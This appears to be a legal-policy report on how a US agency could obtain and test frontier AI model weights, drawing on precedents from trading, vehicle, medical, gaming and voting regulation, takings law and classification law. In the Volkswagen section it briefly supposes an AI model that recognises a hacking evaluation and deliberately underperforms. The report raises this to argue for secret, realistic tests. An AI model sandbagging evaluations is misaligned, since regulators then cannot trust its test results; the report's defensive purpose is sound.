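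The Supreme Court allowed police to arrest the junkyard owner for what they found during a regulatory inspection, so a developer's lawyers will worry that a hacking test could turn into a criminal case. Engineers who share that worry will answer as few questions as they can. An agency that wants frank answers should leave criminal investigators off the team. It should also keep to its planned schedule, because repeated visits to one company look like punishment. The Supreme Court required precompliance review partly to stop officials from using inspections as a pretext to harass a business.

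The most common failure is lost time. If the sealed environment doesn't work until the second week, the agency has five days of testing instead of ten, and it may be impossible to tell who was at fault. A trial run with harmless questions on the Friday before the visit would catch many problems. A statute could also add a day of access for each day the servers are down, whatever the cause, so that neither side gains from a delay.

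## How finance, vehicle and medical-device regulators obtain source code

US regulators already examine secret commercial software, from trading programs to slot machines. Companies have mostly accepted this when officials read the code at the company's offices, or when the company needed approval to sell a product. But companies have fought hard against handing over code without a chance to object before a judge. The clearest example is their opposition to a rule on trading software that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed in 2015 and abandoned five years later.

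### Regulation AT

The CFTC regulates US futures markets, where programs now make many trading decisions. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost and regained 1,000 points within 20 minutes. The CFTC then wanted to know more about how trading programs worked, according to Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016). A trading firm's source code is usually its most valuable secret, and the CFTC could get it only by subpoena.

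The CFTC's proposed *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), usually known as Regulation AT, would have required firms to keep all the code they used in live trading, and every change to it, for five years. Staff of the CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected it on request, without a subpoena, according to the law firm Katten's client advisory *Proposed CFTC Regulation To Impact Algorithmic Trading and Traders*.

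Many firms insisted on keeping the subpoena requirement because it let them dispute a demand. They also doubted that the CFTC could protect their code from hackers, or that it had the staff to understand it. Several pointed out that nobody can tell from code alone what a program did on a particular day, because that also depends on the market data and settings. Others rented their software from vendors who would not show them the code. Better Markets, an advocacy group, supported the rule because investigators could not reconstruct a manipulative program from market data. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, accepted a duty to preserve code and to produce it when appropriate. The main disagreement was over who would decide when producing it was appropriate.

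In November 2016 the CFTC voted two to one to revise the proposal. The revised *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) would let staff obtain source code without a subpoena only through a "special call" that the commissioners had approved. It would also require firms to keep their programs' log files. The CFTC said it wanted code only occasionally, for example to understand a market breakdown. Staff might read the code at the firm's offices, on computers with no network connection or on secure CFTC systems, and the CFTC would choose which.

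*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) argued that the special call would save no time, because it would need a vote of the commissioners just as a subpoena did, and would only take away the owner's say. Giancarlo wanted the rule itself to require staff to read code at the owner's premises or on offline computers, and to return it afterwards. Hackers had recently taken 21.5 million personnel records from one federal agency, and a former employee of a banking regulator had lost two thumb drives holding thousands of its files. He also warned that foreign governments would copy the rule, which would weaken US objections to Chinese demands for source code.

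The CFTC replied that subpoenas are for investigating suspected violations, while its market staff may need to read code when nobody is under suspicion. This was a weak reason to drop the subpoena, since *Morton Salt* lets an agency issue one without suspecting anybody. The special call also gave firms no hearing before they had to comply. In *Patel* the year before, the Supreme Court had required such a hearing for most businesses, though the CFTC could have argued that futures trading is closely regulated and therefore exempt.

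The proposal stalled after Giancarlo became the CFTC's chairman in 2017. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), adopted by three votes to two, withdrew it and rejected any plan to make firms hand over source code without a subpoena. The CFTC replaced the proposal with the general *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), which apply to exchanges instead of trading firms. Exchanges must prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, but have some freedom to decide how.

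By the end, the two sides nearly agreed on how often the CFTC would see code, and even on where its staff would read it. The CFTC might have kept the power to inspect code if it had written an option for on-site review and a quick hearing into the rule. An agency that wants access to weights should include both in its first draft.

### What financial examiners can still ask for

The CFTC can still subpoena code. Examiners at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets, can also ask for it during a routine examination. They made many such requests in 2011, not necessarily because they suspected wrongdoing, according to DNA India's *Watchdogs ask Wall Street for algo secrets*. Traders worried that examiners would later take what they had learned to jobs in the industry. The requests were officially voluntary, but Financial Planning's *SEC, FINRA Investigating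 Firms Engaged in High-Frequency Trading* noted that examiners could subpoena the information if a firm refused. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers, made similar requests and can expel members that do not cooperate.

Examiners often find what they need without the code. An SEC official told Institutional Investor (*SEC and Finra Zero In on High Frequency Trading*) that the information tended to be in white papers and sensitive internal documents. In its examination letter *High Frequency Trading*, FINRA asked who could change an algorithm once it was running, who had to approve the change, and how the firm would notice a malfunction. An AI agency could ask a developer almost the same questions before requesting access to the model.

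The U.S. Congress' *Protection of Source Code Act* (2018) would have required the SEC to issue a subpoena before obtaining source code, even in routine examinations, according to Proskauer's *US House Bill Aims to Curtail SEC Staff's Ability*. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) objected that the bill would slow the SEC's response to a flash crash. The bill passed the House 271 to 145, according to Bloomberg's *House Votes to Require SEC Subpoena for Traders' Source Code*, but never became law. Firms had some reason to worry about leaks, because in 2016 hackers had stolen unpublished earnings announcements from the SEC's filing system, and traders used them to make more than $4 million.

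### Toyota's throttle software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand records from carmakers and inspect their premises when it investigates a safety defect. By 2010 many drivers had complained that their Toyotas sped up by themselves, and Toyota was recalling millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by the floor mat. NHTSA brought in NASA engineers to find out whether the electronic throttle could also be at fault. Owners reported such an event only about once in 1.4 billion miles, so driving the cars would not have answered the question.

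While under investigation, Toyota agreed to give NASA's engineers access to its code. According to NASA's *Appendix A Software*, they worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010 in two California offices, one in a Toyota building and the other at a law firm representing Toyota. They agreed not to take code or design documents away. Toyota supplied the computers to NASA's specification, so NASA encrypted its own tools and interim results. The team submitted more than 100 formal requests. Each evening Toyota's staff sent the latest ones to Japan, where colleagues worked on them overnight, and specialists flew in for a week or two at a time.

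The code had more than 280,000 lines, with comments in Japanese. The engineers scanned it with several tools that look for common mistakes, and each tool caught problems that the others missed. They then built simplified models of the throttle logic and used software to search every possible sequence of events for one that could open the throttle unexpectedly. They also tested six cars bought from owners who had complained.

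NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) found no path in the software that would open the throttle wide. Two simultaneous faults in the pedal sensors could do so in theory, but repair records showed no sign of this. NASA cautioned that its failure to find a cause did not rule one out, because no reasonable amount of testing can prove software this complex free of errors. When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood omitted that caution and declared that the verdict was in and there was no electronic cause. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how the agency had reached its conclusions.

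People suing Toyota later got access to the source code for their own experts. Michael Barr, a software engineer, led a team of seven that read the code in a secure room in Maryland from January 2012, according to his account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). His report, more than 800 pages long, came 15 months later and described defects that could cause unintended acceleration. An Oklahoma jury found against Toyota that October. Barr's team and NASA studied the same model of car and reached different conclusions, perhaps partly because Barr had much more time. An agency that finds no defects in a 30-day review should therefore report that it found none in that time, and should keep the tested version available for a second team.

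### Volkswagen and tests from outside

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved diesel cars largely on laboratory measurements of their exhaust. Carmakers had to disclose software that changed how the emissions controls worked, but the EPA did not routinely read their code. For several years Volkswagen's engine software used steering-wheel position, speed and other signals to recognise the laboratory test. It ran the emissions controls fully only during the test, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

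Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models. Reading the code could have exposed the deception sooner, but only if someone had known what to look for in a very large program.

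An AI model that recognises a hacking test and underperforms would cause the same problem. Access to its internals may help, but the West Virginia researchers succeeded with a different outside test. The agency should write its own tests, keep them secret from the developer, and make some look like ordinary work.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually approves medical software without seeing the source code. The manufacturer files a description of the software, its requirements, a structural diagram, a hazard analysis, test results, a version history and a list of known unfixed bugs. Under 2023 guidance, it must add more detail, including the full design specification, if a failure would probably put someone at risk of death or serious injury. If the device can connect to the internet, the manufacturer must also list its software components.

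The FDA looks at source code mainly when something has gone wrong. Its engineers have run code-scanning tools on software from recalled devices. In 2010, after about 56,000 reports of infusion pump problems over five years, the agency invited pump makers to submit their code for analysis before they applied for approval. A reviewer with doubts about any device can also ask for more information and hold up the application until it arrives. Federal law makes it a crime for FDA staff to reveal trade secrets they learn on the job.

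The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, mostly to read medical images. It normally judges them on test results and descriptions of the model and its data, without taking a copy of the weights. But a manufacturer can test an image reader's one job against known diagnoses, whereas no set of correct answers covers everything a general-purpose model might do.

### Slot machines and voting machines

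Nevada, for example, requires slot-machine makers to submit their code for testing before anyone can play the game. Private laboratories approved by the state do much of the testing, and the makers pay them, as AI developers would pay verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. The laboratory checks that the game is random and pays out as claimed, and records a hash of the approved program so that inspectors can check the machines in a casino. Voting-machine vendors submit their code to laboratories accredited by the federal Election Assistance Commission. The laboratory builds the final program from the code it has reviewed, which makes it harder to change the code secretly afterwards. Federal certification is voluntary, but many states require it.

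Insiders have been a serious weakness. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gaming regulator, rigged slot machines he was supposed to check, and used his access to another game's code to predict its winning numbers. Voting software leaked in 2003 from an unprotected server belonging to the vendor Diebold, and in 2021 outsiders copied voting software at county election offices in Colorado and Georgia.

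### How the arrangements compare

| Software | Legal basis | Who holds the code | Where officials read it | Safeguards | Known leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading programs (CFTC) | Subpoena | The firm, and the CFTC if it takes a copy | Depends on the case | Court challenge; confidentiality laws | Accidental disclosures of confidential information, according to Giancarlo |
| Trading programs (SEC and FINRA) | Examination request, backed by subpoena or membership rules | The firm, and examiners if they take a copy | Depends on the case | Confidentiality laws and rules | Unpublished company filings, stolen from the SEC in 2016 |
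| Toyota's throttle | Agreement during a safety investigation | Toyota | Offices that Toyota or its lawyers controlled | Toyota's computers; no removal of code | None widely reported |
| Volkswagen's engines | Approval before sale | Volkswagen | Not read in routine approval | Little needed | None widely reported |
| Medical devices | Approval before sale; inspection | The manufacturer | Rarely read | Criminal penalties for staff who disclose secrets | None widely reported |
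| Slot machines | State licensing | The maker, the laboratory and sometimes the state | Laboratory | Approved laboratories; hashes | Harris's misuse of code in the 1990s |
| Voting machines | State law and federal certification | The vendor and the laboratory | Laboratory | Accredited laboratories; controlled final build | Diebold's server in 2003; county offices in 2021 |

Slot-machine and voting-machine makers hand over their code because many states won't let them sell their machines otherwise. Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests under the same pressure, when regulators withheld approval of its 2016 diesel models. No federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, so an agency has less to offer in return for access and has to rely more on penalties and carefully written terms of access.

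### What carries over to weights

Stolen weights are often much easier to use than stolen source code. Toyota's throttle program is of little use without the engine it controls, and trading code loses much of its value without the firm's data, current settings and fast connections to an exchange. In the example case, anyone with a copy of the weights, the code that runs them and two servers of accelerators could use the model almost at once, including for the hacking that the agency wanted to test. Weights therefore need at least the safeguards that Giancarlo wanted for trading code.

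NASA's engineers could follow the throttle logic by reading it, but nobody can read 2 trillion numbers and learn whether a model can break into a power company. The agency has to run the model, so the room it works in must have enough accelerators. The rest of the Toyota arrangement suits weights well, particularly the use of the owner's computers, built to the testers' specification, with the owner's engineers on call. Its weakness is that encrypting stored files, as NASA did, would not hide the testers' classified questions while the developer's computers process them, so those questions would still need a sealed environment.

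Weights are also harder to smuggle out because of their size. At 40 characters a line, 280,000 lines of code take up about 11 megabytes, which someone could send out of a building in 90 seconds over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second. The 2-terabyte version of the weights would take about six months. The developer can impose that limit without hindering the test, because a slow connection is enough for scores and transcripts, but it would also have to forbid removable drives.

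Traders worry that examiners will change jobs and take remembered trading strategies to a rival. An inspector could not memorize a set of model weights, but could remember the training method found in the developer's code and documents. The agency should therefore leave training code out of its demand unless the test depends on it.

The casino inspectors' check would also help, because developers often keep adjusting a model until release. The developer could give the agency the hash of the released version, and the agency could compare it with the hash of the version it tested. If the two differ, the agency should ask what changed and repeat the main tests if the change could affect the model's hacking ability.

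## Answering trade-secret and takings objections

A developer whose other objections have failed can still argue that its weights are a trade secret and that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for them. The trade-secret argument rarely stops a lawful demand, but it gives the developer good grounds to insist on strict terms. Under the Fifth Amendment argument, the government could owe billions of dollars if officials let the weights reach a rival, but it will probably owe nothing if they test the model and delete their copy.

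### Why weights are trade secrets

Copyright probably doesn't protect weights, according to Musser's *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026), because it covers works with a human author and weights come out of a mathematical training process. Patents are also a poor fit because they make the invention public. A developer could patent a specific technique, but the law excludes abstract ideas, which may include new algorithms and model designs. Musser concludes that weights qualify for protection only under trade-secret law.

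Selling access to a model through an API does not end trade-secret protection for its weights, because customers never see them. But competitors can train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, a technique called distillation, so an agency should also keep secret any transcripts it has from an unreleased model.

A company cannot refuse a lawful demand just because compliance would reveal a secret. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court wrote that there is "no absolute privilege" for trade secrets. Secrecy does affect the terms of the handover. Section 7612, the tax-software provision, is a good template for those terms because it requires numbered copies and named readers.

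### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the leading case on trade secrets as property, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protected Monsanto's pesticide test data to the extent that Missouri law treated the data as a trade secret. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the data, which it had to submit to the EPA to register its pesticides for sale. The EPA could use the data to judge a rival's application and could publish much of it. Whether the EPA's actions were a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

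Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide statute did not specify what the EPA could do with the data companies submitted. A general criminal law already punished officials who leaked trade secrets, but the Court did not treat that law as a promise of secrecy to Monsanto. Without an express promise, Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so it had no takings claim for data it submitted in that period.

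From then until 30 September 1978, a company could mark data as a trade secret, and the EPA could not publish that data or use it for a rival's application. If the EPA later did either with Monsanto's data, it would be taking Monsanto's property, and the government would have to pay for any loss that the rival's payments didn't cover.

After September 1978, companies had ten years of exclusive use of their data on new ingredients, but the EPA could publish most safety data. The Court held that Monsanto could not complain about these terms because it knew them when it submitted the data in exchange for permission to sell.

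Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period. She thought that a criminal penalty for leaks created at least as strong an expectation of secrecy as the 1972 rule, which carried almost no penalty. Her argument is stronger, but the majority's view is the law. A developer should therefore ask for an explicit promise of secrecy in the statute or, failing that, in the demand.

The Court also held that the EPA's action could be a taking even though Monsanto kept its data and could still use it, because a trade secret's value is the advantage it gives over competitors who lack it. An agency therefore can't defend a leak of weights on the ground that the developer still has its own copy. But the Court added that a company has no takings claim for sales it loses because disclosure reveals that its product is harmful. If an agency publishes a finding that a model can break into power companies'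 computer systems, and customers leave, the developer cannot recover those losses as a taking.

### Philip Morris and the divided majority

Monsanto submitted its data voluntarily to get a registration. A developer that complies with a subpoena gets nothing in return, so it is more like the tobacco companies that sued Massachusetts before disclosing anything.

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the health department a list of each brand's ingredients, in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". In *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled against the state by two votes to one. Judge Torruella wrote the lead opinion, and Judge Selya agreed only with the result.

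Torruella used the Supreme Court's three-part test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), under which a judge considers the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The companies had spent millions of dollars on formulas for brands worth billions, and had some reason to expect secrecy. But Torruella found the character of the action decisive, because the law would destroy the secrets for a merely possible benefit. Texas already collected the same kind of list in confidence, and the companies had never challenged its law.

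Selya thought most of this was unnecessary. He read *Monsanto* to mean that once an owner reasonably expects secrecy, the government must pay if it uses or reveals the secret, however good its reasons. He also wanted courts to consider treating the loss of a trade secret like the seizure of land, which requires payment without weighing interests. Torruella replied that Selya's reading would endanger many existing laws, including one that lets the EPA reveal confidential data about chemicals to prevent an unreasonable risk to health.

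The dissenting judge, Lipez, also favoured the three-part test, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2004). Two of the three judges therefore supported the test and two supported the result, but only Torruella supported both. The case doesn't bind courts in California or Washington State, although the citation tracker Syfert lists two 2026 rulings that cite it.

An AI agency could rely on the model's danger only under Torruella's approach, because under Selya's the danger would not reduce what the government owes.

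### xAI's challenge to a California law

The most recent test of these ideas is xAI's lawsuit against California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, stresses that developers don't have to publish weights or source code. xAI argues that even the summary would reveal its trade secrets without compensation, and that requiring it violates the First Amendment.

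On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-data law while xAI's lawsuit continues. For its takings claim, xAI had to show that the information the law covers qualifies as a trade secret (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). Bernal found that it had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Washington State. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and the court could decide that on the First Amendment argument alone.

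Unlike xAI, a developer defending its weights could point to a specific file and show how carefully it guards that file. But it would lose xAI's main argument, that publication destroys a secret, because giving weights to an agency in confidence would not destroy the secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, even counts it in xAI's favour that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's needs.

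Hattingh also doubts xAI's claim that the law amounts to an outright seizure, partly because the government wouldn't acquire the secret. That reason wouldn't apply to a weight transfer, since the agency would hold a working copy.

### What the agency does with its copy

One of three later rules that add to *Penn Central* comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), where the Supreme Court held that regulation is a taking if it leaves land with no economic use. Musser calls this the "total wipeout" rule. The Court warned that owners of other kinds of property must expect that regulation might make their property worthless, so Torruella declined to apply the rule to trade secrets.

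*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal program that tried to keep raisin prices up by requiring growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year. The Supreme Court held that physically taking goods requires payment just as taking land does, even though the growers kept a right to any profit left over after the government sold the raisins.

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It held that forcing an owner to admit outsiders is a taking even if the access is temporary, and that a shorter stay reduces only the compensation owed. But the Court exempted searches that comply with the Fourth Amendment, because owners never had a right to keep out an official making a reasonable search. It also said the government may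 make a permit or licence conditional on reasonable health and safety inspections.

An agency could do three things with a copy of the weights, and these rules apply differently to each.

| Rule | Tests it, then deletes it | Keeps it or uses it for its own work | Gives it to rivals or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Penn Central* | Probably no taking, since the developer loses little | Unclear | Probably a taking |
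| Total loss (*Lucas*) | No; the model can still earn money | No | Arguable, if the rule extends beyond land |
| Seized goods (*Horne*) | Arguable, if copying counts as seizing | Probably a taking | Probably a taking |
| Entry (*Cedar Point*) | Exceptions probably apply | Exceptions stop applying when the test ends | No exception applies |
| Likely payment | Little or nothing | A licence fee | The value of the lost advantage |

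If the agency has a warrant and tests the model on the developer's computers, the visit is a reasonable search and therefore not a taking under *Cedar Point*. A copy obtained by subpoena is harder to classify. Courts treat a subpoena as a kind of search, so the same exception should cover a copy that a judge has ordered the developer to produce. The developer would cite *Horne* and argue that officials have taken possession of its goods. But the growers in *Horne* lost the raisins they handed over, while the developer can still use and sell its model. Even if the developer won, it would lose very little from 30 days of secret testing, after which the agency deletes its copy.

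The developer might also seek compensation for a delayed launch. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as an automatic taking, so a claim over a delay of a few weeks would be weak.

Suppose the NSA keeps its copy of a model after reviewing it and uses the model to find holes in foreign networks. No competitor has gained anything, so the developer still has the competitive advantage that *Monsanto* protects. Under *Horne*, however, it is enough for a taking that the government took the goods for itself. The developer has also lost a sale, because the government buys AI models and would otherwise have had to pay for this one. *Horne* seems the better guide because the agency is now using the product rather than regulating it, so the agency should buy a licence.

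The government would be most likely to commit a taking if it deliberately gave the weights to a rival or the public. Doing so would end the developer's right to exclude others, which the Court in *Monsanto* called central to the very definition of a trade secret. Judges Torruella and Selya would probably both find a taking, though Torruella would first consider whether publication served a strong public purpose. Such a purpose is hard to imagine, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model would spread the danger. An agency is more likely to share the weights with a contractor that also builds models. In that case, the contractor's engineers should sign the kind of non-compete agreement that section 7612 requires of outside experts.

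### Why a developer usually gets money

A developer that expects a taking will usually fail to get a court order blocking it in advance. In *Monsanto*, the trial judge had barred the EPA from applying parts of the pesticide statute. The Supreme Court vacated that order because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards, and the Fifth Amendment does not require the government to pay before it takes property. A developer claiming more than $10,000 from the federal government has six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides the case without a jury.

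A court can still block a demand that no statute authorises, but the developer is then arguing about the agency's authority rather than about a taking. To claim compensation, it generally has to accept that the agency acted lawfully. In *Philip Morris* the appeals court left the order blocking the law in place, but Judge Torruella explained in a footnote that this was only because Massachusetts had not objected to that form of relief on appeal.

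Developers could also use a takings claim as a defence to a fine, as the growers did in *Horne*. The growers refused to hand over their raisins to the government, which fined them nearly $700,000. They argued that the demand was an unlawful taking, and the Supreme Court cancelled the fine. A developer facing fines of $1 million a day for withholding its weights would surely try the same defence. The growers could raise it partly because of features of the farm statute, so Congress could weaken the defence by giving developers a clear route to compensation.

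The developer would find it harder to recover its losses from a leak the government did not intend. The government owes compensation for a taking only when the law authorises its action, and no law authorises an employee to sell the weights or hackers to steal them. The developer would probably have to sue for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which has broad exceptions. The suit might still succeed. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court let a drug maker pursue a claim under the Act after the FDA put its trade secrets on a public website.

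### Putting a price on a leaked model

Just compensation usually means market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts measure the owner's loss, which may differ from the government's gain. An unreleased model has no sales record, so experts would have to estimate its value from the developer's earlier models and its business plans.

The developer's loss from a leak is better measured by how long its advantage would have lasted anyway than by the cost of training, which is easy to find but which, if spent again, would not make the weights secret. Suppose the developer expected the model to earn $500 million a month in profit for a year, but only $200 million a month if rivals could sell the same model. The loss is $300 million a month, or $3.6 billion over the year. But if rivals would have caught up in four to seven months, which is UK AISI's estimate of the open-weight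 lag in hacking ability, the loss falls to between $1.2 billion and $2.1 billion. The government's experts would argue for the low end, and would subtract any sales the developer lost because the test revealed a danger.

Market value also leaves out most of the harm to the public. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights and kept them to itself, the developer's sales might hardly change, so the award could be small even if the theft did enormous damage to other people.

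A hosted test costs far less. The agency in the example case needs two servers with 16 accelerators in total, which would run for 11,520 accelerator-hours in 30 days. At an assumed rental price of $3 per accelerator-hour, that comes to about $35,000. The government may not owe this money, since companies normally bear the cost of complying with regulation, but offering to pay it would remove an easy complaint.

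### Terms that reduce the risk

Musser suggests four ways for lawmakers to reduce the risk of takings claims:

- rely less on disclosure, and set performance standards where possible;
- avoid promising secrecy for information that companies submit to get a licence or another benefit;
- give companies a way to claim compensation before they go to court, such as arbitration;
- prepare to defend the law, since the government can sometimes take property without paying in an emergency or to protect public health.

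The advice against promising secrecy follows from *Monsanto*, in which only data that the EPA had promised to protect could support a claim. It makes sense for test results that an agency may later want to publish, but it's bad advice for weights, which no agency should publish. Without a promise, handing over the weights might end their trade-secret status, and a developer would have the same reason to sue in advance as the tobacco companies. An agency can promise to keep the weights secret and still reserve the right to publish its findings.

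Some scholars also object to the missing promise under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from making people give up a constitutional right, such as payment for their property, in return for an unrelated benefit. Monsanto raised this objection and lost because the Court saw the registration as a fair exchange in an industry that the government had long regulated. Torruella limited that ruling to cases in which the company gets something valuable, such as Monsanto's ten years of exclusive use, and said that permission to sell a legal product wasn't enough.

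In *Horne*, the government argued that the growers had accepted the raisin programme by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice Roberts answered that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Defenders of a licensing law for frontier models would have to persuade judges that a model able to break into power companies is dangerous in the way pesticides are. They seem likely to succeed in defending a condition that allows confidential safety tests, which *Cedar Point* supports. A condition that let the government keep and use the weights would probably fail because it would have little to do with safety.

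For the example case, the statute or the demand could include a clause like this:

> "The agency will keep the weights secret, use them only to test Model X for hacking ability, and delete every copy within 30 days. It may publish its findings, but not the weights or any working attack. If anyone obtains the weights from the government or its contractors without permission, the United States will pay the developer's resulting loss in market value. An arbitrator will set the amount within 180 days, and either side may then ask the Court of Federal Claims to review it."

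The promise to pay needs to be in a statute, because an agency generally can't commit the government to an open-ended debt by itself. The promise would cover theft and accidents, for which a takings claim would probably fail. It would also give the agency a financial reason to test the model on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy that could leak from the agency's own.

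## Using secrecy and classification law

Declaring a model a state secret would not give the government a copy of its weights. Classification law controls who may see information and how they must guard it, but it does not require a private owner to hand the information over. The ordinary classification rules don't apply to most private models. Laws on nuclear weapons and patents do restrict secrets that private people create, but they would not give an agency a model to test for hacking ability either.

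### What the ordinary order covers

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for most classified information. An official may classify something only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information falls into a listed category, such as scientific matters relating to national security.
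4. The official can reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security.

The model in the example case fails the ownership condition because a private company trained it for its own purposes. An agency can't get around this by announcing that it now controls the model. The current executive order keeps the definition of "control" from the 1995 order it replaced, which is the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. An agency that had no part in training the model did not originate it.

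A government contract can make a version of a private model subject to the classification order. If the Pentagon pays the developer to fine-tune a model on classified reports, it can classify the fine-tuned version, because the government had that version produced and the model might reproduce passages from the reports. The base model stays private. If the government paid for the whole training run, it could probably classify all the weights, but its right to a copy would come from the contract.

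Similarly, when the government tests a model, it can classify its questions, the scores and any transcripts that reveal the questions without classifying the weights. But a developer that trained on those transcripts would put government secrets into its next model, so it should keep them away from its training systems.

Putting a copy of a model's weights on a classified computer does not make the original secret. In May 2025, according to the blog post *Classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative took the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network with no outside connection. The public continued to use o3 through ChatGPT.

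### Classified tests of private models

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government keeps both its benchmark and its thresholds secret under Executive Order 14409. The models it tests also remain private. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore learn that its model is covered without learning why, and it can't repeat the test to check the score.

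Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks secret while publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. This is sensible because test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, while a rough threshold reveals little.

The order also calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which bind a developer only if it agrees to them. Conner notes that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to UK AISI, which tests American models before release. Classification could not impose such a limit on a privately trained model, so the limit would have to come from an agreement with the developer or from export controls.

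S. 2938 would also have the Energy Department run classified tests, but the department's power to demand weights would come from a separate provision on what developers must provide. Deleting the word "classified" from the bill would not change what the department could obtain.

### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reaches much further into private work. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed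 an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources, and whose work the government then classified.

Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect faces up to ten years. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

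The main test of that power is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from a federal district court in Wisconsin. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and written a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government, which already had the text, sued to stop publication. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same facts. The government replied that the article was dangerous because it brought certain concepts together for the first time, and the physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described.

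Judge Warren doubted that anyone could build the bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would infringe free speech, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. He blocked the technical parts because of this "disparity of risk".

The decision is a weak precedent. After other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and the article ran in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The Seventh Circuit had dismissed the appeal in October without deciding who was right. No higher court has ruled on whether the government can treat privately created information as secret from birth.

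### A model that can produce nuclear weapons information

The nuclear law does not help the agency in the example case, because the ability to hack is not data about atomic weapons. The result could be different for a model that can explain how to build such a weapon.

A model's answers might be Restricted Data even if it assembled them from public sources, as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could infer that the developer had reason to expect harm, especially if the developer had already warned about nuclear risks. Such an inference would discourage developers from publishing candid warnings.

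It is harder to say whether the weights themselves are Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models whose weights anyone can download and models that stay on the developer's servers. With published weights, users can extract whatever nuclear information training put there, so the weights might be born secret. With a hosted model, the developer can filter the answers, and perhaps only the answers would be secret. The criminal ban in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* covers any "model" that incorporates Restricted Data, but Congress presumably meant a physical model in 1954.

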